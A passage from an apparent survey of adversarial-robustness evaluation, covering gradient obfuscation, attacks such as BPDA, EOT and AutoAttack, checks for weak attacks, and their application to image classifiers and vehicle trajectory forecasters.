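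For the same reason, a test in which EOT brings no improvement is hard to interpret. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that EOT was no stronger than plain PGD against its randomised classifier, and concludes that the ordinary gradients are reliable. This result alone is weak evidence, because both attacks could be stuck in the same place. The paper's other tests make it more convincing. The classifier's accuracy held up against 1,000 steps and ten random restarts, and a gradient-free attack was less effective than the gradient-based ones.

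### The correction on activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) switches off random neurons in each layer of a trained network. It makes $r$ random draws per layer, so a neuron that accounts for a share $p$ of the layer's total activation is kept with probability $1-(1-p)^r$. SAP then scales up the remaining activations to compensate for those removed. Its designers had tested it only with an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used EOT with ten samples per step and fixed a numerical instability caused by dividing by numbers close to zero during scaling. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero at the bound of 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten, accuracy stayed below 10 per cent.

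However, they had attacked a faulty re-implementation of SAP. In 2020 Guneet Dhillon, the lead author of the SAP paper, and Nicholas Carlini, who had written the re-implementation, published a joint correction. SAP averages the network's outputs over many passes, but the re-implementation did not. It needed $r=2m$ instead of the recommended $r=m$ to match the reported accuracy of about 83 per cent on ordinary images. In a layer of 1,000 equally active neurons, this switches off 14 per cent of them instead of 37 per cent.

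The EOT attack failed against the correct version, with outputs averaged over 100 passes. Even with more than 10,000 steps, it produced its target label less than half the time, and SAP kept the accuracy its designers had claimed. Dhillon and Carlini then computed perturbations on the plain network, without SAP, and 70 per cent of them succeeded against SAP, so effective perturbations existed and the adaptive attack was failing to find them. Finally, they used SAP for the forward pass and took the gradients from the plain network, which is BPDA with the undefended model as the stand-in, and accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent.

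The original conclusion about SAP was therefore right, but the original attack did not support it. The case also shows that the three forms of obfuscation do not correspond one-to-one with three attacks, since BPDA defeated this randomised defence.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients, and reparameterisation

The third form arises in long chains of computation, because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive steps. A hundred steps with a derivative of 0.9 each shrink the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a hundred steps with a derivative of 1.1 enlarge it almost 14,000 times. Defences that run a network repeatedly to clean up an input create such chains.

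*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) builds on the observation that adversarial images are improbable under a generative model of ordinary ones. The defence replaces an image's colour values one at a time, each with the most probable value within a small distance. Each choice depends on earlier ones, so purifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 sequential steps. Song and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box because the attacker has the classifier's weights. But according to Athalye and colleagues, they dismissed attacks through the purification step as too difficult and too computationally demanding. Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating through those steps by using BPDA, with the identity in place of purification on the backward pass.

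Reparameterisation is another way to avoid differentiating through the chain. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the defence leaves alone, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$ for every $z$. The search then runs over $z$ instead of $x$:

$$\max_z\ L\big(f(h(z))\big)\quad\text{subject to } h(z)\text{ staying within the bound around }x .$$

Suppose a preprocessor uses a long optimisation to replace each observed track with the nearest one a car could drive. An attacker who searches over steering and acceleration will propose only drivable tracks. The preprocessor returns these unchanged, so the attacker can differentiate through the model of the car's motion instead of through the preprocessor. *AdvDO* already searches over acceleration and curvature, though it does so to keep its tracks realistic.

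The method depends on $g$ leaving $h(z)$ unchanged. Defense-GAN replaces an image with the closest one that a generator $G$ can produce, which it finds by gradient descent from several random starting points. *Defense-GAN* (2018) reports that this gives adequate protection on two datasets, but that the result depends on a well-trained generator and on two settings that are hard to tune. For this defence, the natural choice for $h$ is $G$ itself. On images of handwritten digits, Athalye and colleagues searched for a $z$ whose image $G(z)$ was close to the original but misclassified, and succeeded every time. The average distortion was about 1.4 times what was needed to fool the undefended classifier.

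This attack would defeat a defence that always found the closest image. Defense-GAN finds it only approximately, and it shifted the adversarial images enough to make the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA instead, which reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55 per cent. In their conference talk, they presented lowering it further as a challenge.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues met the challenge in the 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017). They too searched over $z$, but they added a small random displacement to $G(z)$ and averaged over many such displacements, as in EOT. The attack therefore favoured images that still fool the classifier after a slight shift, such as the one caused by the defence's imperfect search for the closest image. Accuracy fell to 3 per cent with the same distortion limit and settings, and to 5 per cent with the settings recommended in the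 Defense-GAN paper. The earlier figure of 55 per cent had therefore greatly overstated the defence's robustness, even though it came from an adaptive attack by specialists.

### Nine defences from one conference

These attacks come from a case study of defence papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Of the 13 accepted, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. The papers they left out include two with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They tested each defence within the limits its designers had set, so the rows below do not form a ranking.

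| Defence | Form of obfuscation | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy in the case study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| SAP | Stochastic | 51% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |
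| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | 96% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | 16% | 15% |

The designers' figures for SAP and adversarial training come from robust-ml, a website that lists defences and independent analyses. The figure for Defense-GAN comes from Jalal and colleagues. The SAP row is for a bound of about 0.015 and is based on the faulty re-implementation. The figures for thermometer encoding and PixelDefend are for classifiers without adversarial training.

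Athalye and colleagues counted six of the nine defences as completely circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly circumvented. They attributed the failures to obfuscation partly because the designs contain a step that breaks or randomises the gradients, or a long chain of computation. The attack results were also evidence of obfuscation. For example, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80 per cent accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67 per cent on adversarial images computed for another network.

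Local intrinsic dimensionality is the least obvious case. It summarises the distances between an input and its nearest neighbours. Its developers used it to detect adversarial images, though they told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence. The gradient shows how to change the distances to the current neighbours, but it does not account for other images becoming the nearest neighbours as the input moves. The developers' adaptive attack failed every time, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Without a limit, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so the search must have been stuck. None of the three remedies was needed. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and computed images that the classifier misread with high confidence. The detector passed 97 per cent of them as normal, compared with 98 per cent of unaltered images.

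The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both train on adversarial examples. Such training adds no rounding, randomness or long loop to the finished classifier, so an attacker can differentiate it like any other network. Attacks on the model of Mądry and colleagues succeeded on many images, but on no more than its designers had reported. The designers had also run the usual checks for obfuscation.

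The cascade version saves computation by attacking one network thoroughly, adding the resulting adversarial examples to the training data of a second, and training the second with one-step attacks only. It is much less robust than ordinary adversarial training, with 16 per cent accuracy at a bound of 0.015 compared with over 70 per cent. Its designers had measured this with a strong attack and claimed no more.

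Before publishing, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the defence designers' results with the designers' own attacks and showed the designers the new attacks. These precautions did not catch the error in SAP. Dhillon and Carlini write that it was found only because both teams had released their code.

### What a finding of obfuscation implies

When PGD stalls on useless gradients, the worst-case error may be far higher than the error PGD has found. In the earlier measure of surviving protection, $R_a$ is then unknown, and it would be a mistake to assume that it equals $R_0$, the error without any defence.

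The half-metre grid has zero gradient in each of the following three cases, but it protects the car in only one. With a perturbation bound of 1 metre, it gives no protection to a car in the middle of its lane. With a bound of 0.2 metres, it protects the same car completely, because every permitted offset rounds to zero, whereas the undefended forecast could move by 0.4 metres. If the car is already 0.2 metres off centre, the grid makes the forecast worse, because a further shift of 0.06 metres moves it by a whole metre instead of 0.12 metres.

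The image defences differ in the same way. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30 per cent accuracy at a bound of 0.031, while adversarial training alone kept 47 per cent. Athalye and colleagues attribute the gap to the weak attack used in thermometer encoding's training. PixelDefend added no measurable robustness to an adversarially trained classifier, but ME-Net kept some accuracy even under BPDA and EOT combined. Bender and colleagues argue that high accuracy under white-box attack together with fair accuracy under black-box attack suggests some obfuscation and some real improvement. Stronger attacks are needed to determine how much of each there is, and the history of Defense-GAN is a reason to treat any remaining robustness as provisional.

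Informative gradients do not guarantee robustness either. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) examines two defences. Pixel Deflection, which includes a replacement step without a derivative, fell to zero accuracy under BPDA. The other defence, which cleans the image with a neural network before classification, fell from a claimed 75 per cent to zero under plain PGD through the whole system.

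A moving average resembles that second defence. It is deterministic and has an exact derivative, so filter smoothing cannot obfuscate gradients in any of the three ways. Random augmentation adds no operation to the predictor, but training can still produce a network whose gradients point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues class this under the wider term "gradient masking". An augmented forecaster therefore still needs checking.

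## How to test whether measured robustness is real

When an attack does little damage, the model may be robust or the attack may not have worked properly. To find out which, researchers look for results that a working attack should not produce, and they test the attack on problems where they already know the answer.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that often accompany gradient obfuscation:

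1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after every small step and can correct its course, so it should find more harmful inputs than a single jump to the edge of the bound. If it finds fewer, the later gradients are probably misleading it.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack, so knowing more about the model cannot make the best available attack weaker. Bender and colleagues call this combination a strong indication of obfuscation.
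3. Attacks without a perturbation bound succeed less than 100 per cent of the time. With no bound, the attacker can turn the input into any other input, including one that the model labels differently.
4. Random sampling finds harmful inputs where gradient attacks find none. Harmful images usually fill a tiny part of the permitted region, and an attack that climbs the loss should reach them long before blind guessing does.
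5. A larger bound does not increase success. The larger region contains the smaller one, so every perturbation that worked before is still available.

In symbols, the last reason is

$$\varepsilon<\varepsilon'\ \Rightarrow\ S_\varepsilon\subset S_{\varepsilon'}\ \Rightarrow\ \max_{\delta\in S_\varepsilon}L\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in S_{\varepsilon'}}L .$$

An attack's success rate can stay level for a while as the perturbation limit grows, but it must eventually reach 100 per cent, so a long plateau below that is suspicious. Comparisons of iterative attacks with one-step attacks and random sampling are only rules of thumb, because one long jump can land on a harmful input that small steps miss.

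The half-metre rounding grid from the previous section produces four of the five signs. PGD started at zero finds no error at any bound, or with no bound at all. Yet 20 random offsets within 1 metre have a 93 per cent chance of including one that causes the full 2-metre error to the chosen side. Random guessing is a black-box attack, so a black-box attack also outperforms PGD here. The fifth sign, a one-step attack outperforming PGD, is absent because the one-step attack also has a zero gradient and does equally badly.

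### A defence without the signs

Many researchers came to use the signs as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so, including the feature-level smoothing paper from the previous section. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

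As a counterexample, Popovic and colleagues chose an existing defence, parametric noise injection. During each prediction it replaces a weight $v$ with $v+\alpha\eta$, where $\eta$ is random noise with the same spread as the weights in that layer and $\alpha$ is a noise strength that the network learns in training. The designers of this defence had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large set of photographs, using adversarial training with and without the noise. They then ran ten-step PGD with five restarts, first in its ordinary form and then with EOT, averaging 25 noisy gradients at each step. These are the results for a bound of 4/255, or about 0.016:

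| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | not needed |
| One noise strength per layer | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| One per channel | 82.5% | 60.4% | 42.6% |
| One per weight | 79.8% | 63.4% | 48.0% |

When each layer used a single noise strength, an apparent gain of 9.7 percentage points became a loss of 6.4 points. The same reversal occurred in all 16 comparisons, which covered two bounds, noise in either weights or activations, and a second type of network.

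The warning signs are probably absent because the noise makes each gradient less accurate but still roughly right on average. The attack still increases the loss, but less efficiently. Ten steps still lower accuracy more than one does (to 60.6 per cent, compared with 71.2, for the network with one strength per layer), and there is no reason for a larger bound to stop helping the attack. The signs, which reveal stalled attacks, can therefore miss attacks that noise has only slowed.

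The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' report that the signs were absent and did not publish a full replication on their own networks. Still, PGD with EOT shows that the noise had added no robustness there. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist but concede that even this may leave cases undetected. SAP, a defence that resisted EOT but fell to BPDA, is one such case.

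A warning sign can also appear without obfuscation. Suppose an attacker targets the undefended forecast $2s_6$ with ten steps of 1 centimetre each. The attack can move $s_6$ by at most 10 centimetres, so the error is 0.2 metres whether the bound is 10 centimetres or 1 metre. The gradient is exact, but the error plateaus because the steps are too small. The signs are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for obfuscation, though any of them is good reason to examine the attack.

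### The 2019 checklist and robustness curves

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, covers the whole test, including obfuscation. It recommends that researchers state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, design adaptive attacks, and report accuracy on ordinary inputs. It also recommends running different kinds of attacks, including transfer and gradient-free ones, checking that extra iterations no longer make the attacks more successful, and releasing the code and trained model.

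It also recommends plotting results over a range of bounds, which would reveal a plateau and avoid a misleading choice of bound. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) gives an example with two small Fashion-MNIST networks, one trained on perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel and the other on perturbations of up to 0.2. Their accuracies were 73.0 and 75.3 per cent in a test with a bound of 0.1, but 8.4 and 68.2 per cent with a bound of 0.2.

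Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that rankings are just as sensitive. When they varied the bound on the perturbation's Euclidean size, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Rankings also depended on how they measured the perturbation. The network that ranked first under a limit on the change to each pixel ranked between 13th and 16th under three other measures. For forecasters, robustness to displaced positions may therefore not carry over to an attack that perturbs acceleration, even if the resulting paths are equally far from the original.

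Scionis and colleagues also point out that using more queries in an attack can only lower a network's curve. They argue that further testing is unnecessary if a test with few queries already shows a new defence to be clearly worse than an established one. This is sensible for screening but not quite conclusive, because the established defence's true curve may also lie below its estimate.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

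Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 as a strong standard attack that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- APGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. When progress stalls, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far.
- APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio is the same search with a different loss.
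- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the most harmful one within the bound.
- Square is a black-box attack that changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy can make gradients vanish when a classifier is very confident. Suppose a classifier has two classes and the right one leads by a score of $d$. The gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to $1/(1+e^{d})$, which is 0.0067 for a lead of 5 and about $2\times10^{-22}$ for a lead of 50. Multiplying every score by ten therefore leaves all the labels unchanged but practically switches off the gradient. The alternative loss is

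$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} ,$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the right class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 0 and −5 it equals −0.5, and for 50, 0 and −50 it is still −0.5.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 defended models, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness tests that also presents a software toolkit for them. They measured lower accuracy than the designers had in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed perturbation bound (8/255 for its usual CIFAR-10 ranking).

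RobustBench generally excludes models that have zero gradients, make random predictions or run an optimisation loop during prediction. These exclusions are close to the three forms of obfuscation, so the leaderboard is mainly informative about models that an attacker can differentiate. The rules would allow filter smoothing but exclude randomized smoothing.

AutoAttack can run on the complete system and follow gradients through the defence, so it is more than a static attack, but it is not adaptive because it is not designed for the specific defence being tested. It has no BPDA stand-in for a rounding step and no objective for fooling a detector along with the classifier, and the standard version does not average over random draws. If a preprocessor rounds its input, the three gradient-based attacks receive a zero gradient and only Square can make progress. High accuracy may then mean that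 the defence is strong or that the attack is weak, and Scionis and colleagues point out that AutoAttack provides no way to tell which.

AutoAttack can miss adversarial inputs even on networks with useful gradients. Scionis and colleagues used 17 networks to select combinations of attacks, then tested those combinations on 13 others. Under a Euclidean bound, one ImageNet network's accuracy was 20.3 per cent with AutoAttack and 15.5 per cent with their largest combination. When the bound applied to each pixel separately, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Talluri also cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. This attack handles the parts of the loss separately, because the gradient of one part can otherwise outweigh that of the other.

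The new combinations do not solve the problem of obfuscation. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that the resulting tests are unreliable for defences with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable steps. They measure how close a combination comes to the best result from their own collection of attacks, so a combination can score well even if every attack in the collection fails.

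### Testing the attack itself

A poor implementation of the attack can also inflate measured robustness. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise a benchmark of 102 attacks on nine networks. For each network, they combine the best results of all the attacks into one curve and score each attack by how close it comes to that curve. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 per cent in one software library and 26 per cent in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A defence tested with the second library could appear considerably robust even if the test was well designed.

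Pintor and colleagues had earlier proposed automatic checks in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022). Their six indicators cover the following problems:

- the gradients are missing or zero;
- repeated predictions for the same input disagree;
- the attack passes through a harmful input but returns a harmless one;
- the loss is still rising when the attack stops;
- the perturbation works on a stand-in model but not on the defended one;
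- the attack fails even without a bound.

Some of these problems are simple to fix. For example, an attack that keeps the most harmful input it has tried, instead of the last one, cannot lose an earlier success. The benchmark that Cinà and colleagues describe records every attack's results this way.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann and colleagues plant a harmful input and check whether an attack can find it. Their binarization test keeps most of the defended network but replaces its final layer with a two-class classifier. They train this classifier to put the original image and random points near it in one class, and a few points at the edge of the permitted region in the other. A harmful input is therefore certain to exist, so an attack that fails to find one is too weak. For 11 of the 13 defences they examined, the original attack failed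 this test, whereas stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed. An attack that passes may still be too weak, because the real network's harmful inputs may be harder to find than the planted ones.

A similar test is possible for attacks on forecasters. For the forecaster that smooths its input with a three-point moving average and then repeats the last step, the worst error within a 1-metre bound is known to be 1.67 metres. If the attack code reports zero, it has probably ignored the filter's derivative. A result of 1.2 metres probably means that the attack stopped too early. The test takes seconds to run and would catch the misuse of BPDA described in the previous section.

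Diagnostics that need less computation examine the path an attack takes through the permitted region, but they are hard to interpret. Durgule recorded the loss at each PGD step and the agreement between successive gradients. He concludes that neither reliably indicates robustness, partly because the losses of his two adversarially trained networks looked alike although their accuracies were 8.4 and 68.2 per cent. That comparison is flawed because he recorded the losses with a bound of 0.1, where the accuracies were nearly equal, and the large difference appears only at 0.2. His result for gradient agreement is more convincing, because agreement at the first step averaged 0.76 for one network and 0.20 for the other, even though the two were about equally robust at 0.1.

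Talluri's toolkit screens models for gradient masking before it runs computationally intensive attacks. He reports that the screening was right in 92 per cent of the configurations it flagged. A defence designer would also want to know how many masked models it missed, which this figure does not measure. Talluri also reports that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain training settings, which is another reason to check augmented forecasters for masking.

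### What changes for forecasters

Most of these standards assume a classifier, and some do not transfer to trajectory predictors. Two of AutoAttack's components compute their losses from class scores, and FAB needs a boundary between labels. A tester could reuse APGD's step-size rule with average displacement error (ADE) as the objective, and replace Square's patches with random changes to the track, but the result would be a new attack without AutoAttack's record of breaking defences.

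Forecast error is also a matter of degree, so a tester can't check that the attack's success rate reaches 100 per cent. The closest equivalent is to check that the error keeps growing as the bound grows. For the unfiltered forecaster that repeats the last step, the worst error is three times the bound, so a bound of 10 metres should give an error of 30 metres. The error may legitimately level off if the attack must also respect limits on acceleration. For example, changing a car's acceleration by up to 2 m/s² for 1.2 seconds moves it less than 1.5 metres along its path, so raising the position bound beyond that has no effect. This check therefore requires relaxing all the limits together.

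Random sampling is much more useful for forecasters than for images. In the filtered example, only three of the observed offsets affect the forecast, so at least one of 5,000 random tracks within the 1-metre bound will almost certainly produce an error above 1.5 metres, close to the worst case of 1.67. A network that uses all twelve coordinates and the neighbours' tracks would need more samples, but each run takes little compute. If PGD finds smaller errors than random sampling, something is wrong with the attack or its gradients.

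Scoring only the best of several candidate paths can hide errors. Suppose a forecaster produces five candidates for a car that stays in its lane, each with an ADE of 0.2 metres. An attack makes four of them swerve into the next lane, with an ADE of 3 metres each, and leaves the fifth unchanged. The best-of-five ADE is still 0.2 metres, but the average over the candidates is 2.44 metres, and the ADE of the most probable path is 3 metres if that path is one of the four. A planner that treats the swerve as likely may brake, so the best-of-five score would be a poor measure of the danger.

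Scoring can also interfere with the attack's gradients. With best-of-five scoring, the gradient comes only from the candidate that is currently best. PGD pushes that candidate away until another becomes best, and may then alternate between them. When only the most probable path is scored, the gradient captures how that path will move, but not that a slightly larger perturbation would make a different path the most probable. Both scoring rules can make an attack stall, though neither is a defence. Averaging over all candidates avoids these jumps, so it is worth trying as the attack's objective even when the final score uses another rule.

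### Feasibility limits and the altered future

Requiring the attacker's path to be drivable is reasonable, but it makes attacks much weaker. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) measured this on Trajectron++, a widely used forecaster, by perturbing 1,024 left turns that 16 people had made in a driving simulator. The forecaster received 1.2 seconds of each turn and predicted the next 1.2 seconds. They averaged the error over 100 candidate paths. Every attack in the table below aimed to maximise average displacement error (ADE) and could move an observed position by at most 0.9 metres.

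| What the attacker perturbs | Robust ADE (m) | Mean acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 | 0.5 |
| Positions | 4.045 | 53.4 |
| Positions, within limits based on the dataset | 3.073 | 49.4 |
| Acceleration and curvature | 1.030 | 1.7 |
| Acceleration and curvature, with the future path also constrained | 0.250 | 0.9 |

All rows show the same undefended forecaster, yet its error under attack varies by a factor of 16. If a designer tested an undefended forecaster with the position attack and a defended one with the most restricted attack, a useless defence would appear to remove 94 per cent of the error. The measure of surviving protection makes sense only if $R_0$, $R_s$ and $R_a$ are all measured under the same set of permitted perturbations.

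The large errors in the position rows come from paths that no car could drive, with average accelerations of about five times gravity. The dataset-based limits of Zhang and colleagues hardly helped here. According to Schumann and colleagues, these limits are very loose because the simulator data include collisions with extreme accelerations.

The worst case for drivable paths is higher than 0.250 metres, so some of the apparent robustness in the last row is a failure of the search. When Schumann and colleagues aimed the attack at FDE instead of ADE, under the same constraints, the ADE rose to 0.581 metres. The attack meant to maximise ADE had therefore missed perturbations more than twice as harmful. One likely reason is the penalty they use to enforce the position limit. It grows as the path approaches the limit and pulls the path back towards the original even where a larger deviation is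 allowed. The ADE attack displaced the track by at most 0.15 metres on average, out of a permitted 0.9.

The future path is constrained because altering the past can make the original future unreachable, which would make a comparison with it invalid. Adding the constraint reduced the ADE from 1.030 to 0.250 metres under the ADE attack, but only from 1.059 to 0.581 metres under the FDE attack. The FDE attack is the better guide because it found more harmful inputs both with and without the constraint. Its results suggest that invalid comparisons could account for up to about half of the ADE, though the constraint also excludes some past movements that may have been valid.

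A low Robust ADE does not prove that a predictor is safe either. Schumann and colleagues also designed an attack in which the car follows a path that hits the victim while the forecast stays close to the ordinary one. The ADE against the recorded future was 0.105 or 0.123 metres, depending on the constraint, about the same as without an attack, but 72 per cent of the perturbed paths ended in a collision. The observed part of the track had moved by only 2 or 3 centimetres on average, so much of the danger may come from what the driver does after the forecast. No forecaster could reliably predict that from an almost normal approach.

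### A check that needs only queries

An attack that uses no gradients can reveal whether a defence has merely made them useless to an attacker. *DTP-Attack*, the yes-or-no method described earlier, starts from a track that already succeeds, so it cannot get stuck at a harmless starting point as PGD can. On the half-metre grid with a threshold of 0.9 metres, it could start from an offset of 1 metre and move inwards until it reached 0.25 metres, the smallest offset that rounds up.

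Li and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per traffic scene and tested 100 scenes from each dataset. Most of the improvement came early. In one example, which ran past the usual limit, the mean squared difference between the perturbed and original tracks fell from 9.48 to 1.20 within 24 queries and to 0.29 after 2,007. They tested the attack only on forecasters without defences, so their results show that it can find harmful tracks but not how well it works against smoothing.

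Their reported increase in error of 1.9 to 4.2 times depends heavily on the chosen thresholds and is not an estimate of the worst case. The attack looks for the smallest perturbation that passes the error threshold and is not designed to push the error much higher. On Apolloscape, the threshold was an ADE of 3.5 metres, and the two forecasters' errors under attack were 4.68 and 4.23 metres.

The success rates are similarly ambiguous. An attack on the predicted manoeuvre counted as successful only if the track also satisfied a model of vehicle motion. Attacks succeeded 41 per cent of the time against a forecaster that uses a map, compared with 76 to 81 per cent against the others. Li and colleagues take the lower rate as a sign that the map offers some protection. This is plausible, but the search may also have found fewer drivable tracks for that forecaster.

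A tester can check a defence by running the query attack and PGD with the same threshold and comparing the smallest perturbations they find. If the query attack regularly finds smaller ones, PGD is missing harmful tracks and the Robust ADE measured with PGD is too low. With a randomised defence, the same track may pass the threshold on one query and fail on the next, so each decision needs several queries and the query budget has to grow accordingly. If PGD finds the smaller perturbations, as expected from an attack with more information, this does not rule out obfuscation, because both searches may have missed the most harmful tracks.

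## Input transformations and purification in image classification

Smoothing a track before forecasting has many precedents in image classification, where researchers have tried to remove adversarial perturbations with methods ranging from JPEG compression to diffusion models. Other researchers later tested most of these defences with stronger attacks, so the later results can be compared with those first reported.

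### Compression, resizing and padding

At ICLR 2018, Chuan Guo and colleagues compared five ways of transforming an image before classification. Three were ordinary operations: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels (bit-depth reduction) and JPEG compression. The other two rebuild the image. Total-variation minimisation drops random pixels and fills the gaps as smoothly as possible, and quilting replaces small patches with similar ones from unaltered images. Their own white-box attacks failed, and they thought it was crucial that the attacker did not know the random choices.

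In the case study described earlier, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from over 60 per cent to zero at the smallest perturbation the designers had considered. They matched the attack to whatever blocked the gradient, using EOT for cropping, BPDA, with the identity as the stand-in, for colour reduction and JPEG, and both techniques for the two rebuilding methods. They note that the defence may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how quilting works.

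Cihang Xie and colleagues relied on randomness alone. Their preprocessor resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at random in a 331-pixel frame of zeros, giving 12,528 possible results. Their own attack used only a few fixed resizing and placement patterns because they thought a broader attack was computationally impossible. EOT later cut accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero.

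Attackers did not even need EOT to break these defences. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated the attacks with one random draw per step instead of 30. Against resizing and padding, the attack succeeded every time with 200 gradient computations, as it had with the original 30,000. Against Guo's transformations, it succeeded 99 per cent of the time with 1,000. PGD makes a fresh draw at every step, so many small steps average over the randomness anyway. Xie's team could apparently have broken their own defence with ordinary PGD if they had redrawn the pattern at each step.

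### Stacked random transformations

Raff and colleagues responded in 2019 by adding more randomness, in a defence called BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms). According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), BaRT draws on ten groups of operations, including swirling, zooming, added noise and colour changes, and randomly chooses which to apply, in what order and with what settings. Raff and colleagues attacked it with BPDA and EOT together, training a small network to approximate each transformation and taking the gradients from that network.

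In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT because its code was not public. They tested it on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, against attacks that could change each colour value by at most 16/255.

| Gradients used in the attack | Accuracy, nearly full BaRT | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only |
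|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained imitations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact derivatives wherever they exist | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Using the trained imitations on the backward pass worked less well than ignoring the transformations there. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation depends only on input pixels within 11 places of it, whereas cropping a 224-pixel image can move its content much further. Errors also accumulate when several transformations follow one another.

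Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this kind they could, using only differentiable transformations and tuning their settings with an automated search. The standard EOT attack reduced its accuracy on Imagenette to 70.8 per cent, while their own attack reduced it to 6.3 per cent.

Part of the improvement came from a different objective. The standard attack averages the loss over random draws. Suppose the right class leads by a score of 5 under one draw and trails by 5 under another. With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to 0.007 for the first draw and 0.993 for the second, so the averaged gradient comes almost entirely from the draw that the model already misclassifies. Sitawarin and colleagues average the raw scores first and then maximise the wrong class's lead, which gives both draws equal weight. They also rescale the gradients inside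 the network and add momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Accuracy under attack was 23 per cent with momentum alone and 51 per cent with only the other two changes.

On CIFAR-10, at a bound of 8/255, the new attack made much less difference, lowering accuracy from 33.8 per cent to 29.9. An undefended classifier scored zero. The defence therefore gave real protection, though less than adversarial training, which reached 45.3 per cent with about the same accuracy on ordinary images. The bound was twice as large on Imagenette, so the difference between the datasets may have little to do with the images.

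AutoAttack barely reduced the tuned defence's accuracy on Imagenette, leaving it at 85.5 per cent. Most of its attacks stop at the first misclassification, which may be due to chance when the classifier is randomised. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a randomised defence is robust.

### The invariance argument

Gao and colleagues offer a general reason for these failures. Random transformations also confuse the classifier on ordinary images, so designers retrain it on transformed ones. Successful retraining makes the classifier invariant, which means that its answer no longer depends on the random draw $\theta$:

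$$F(t_\theta(x))=F(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and } \theta .$$

But then the transformation $t_\theta$ has no effect on the attacker's problem either, and an attack on the bare classifier works just as well.

They prove a version of this for a classifier with a single input number. In one class the number is normally distributed around +1, in the other around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier goes by the sign, and the attacker may shift the number by up to $\varepsilon$. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Retraining moves the threshold from 0 to 1, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining randomness. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, their formulas give these values:

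| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| With noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| With noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

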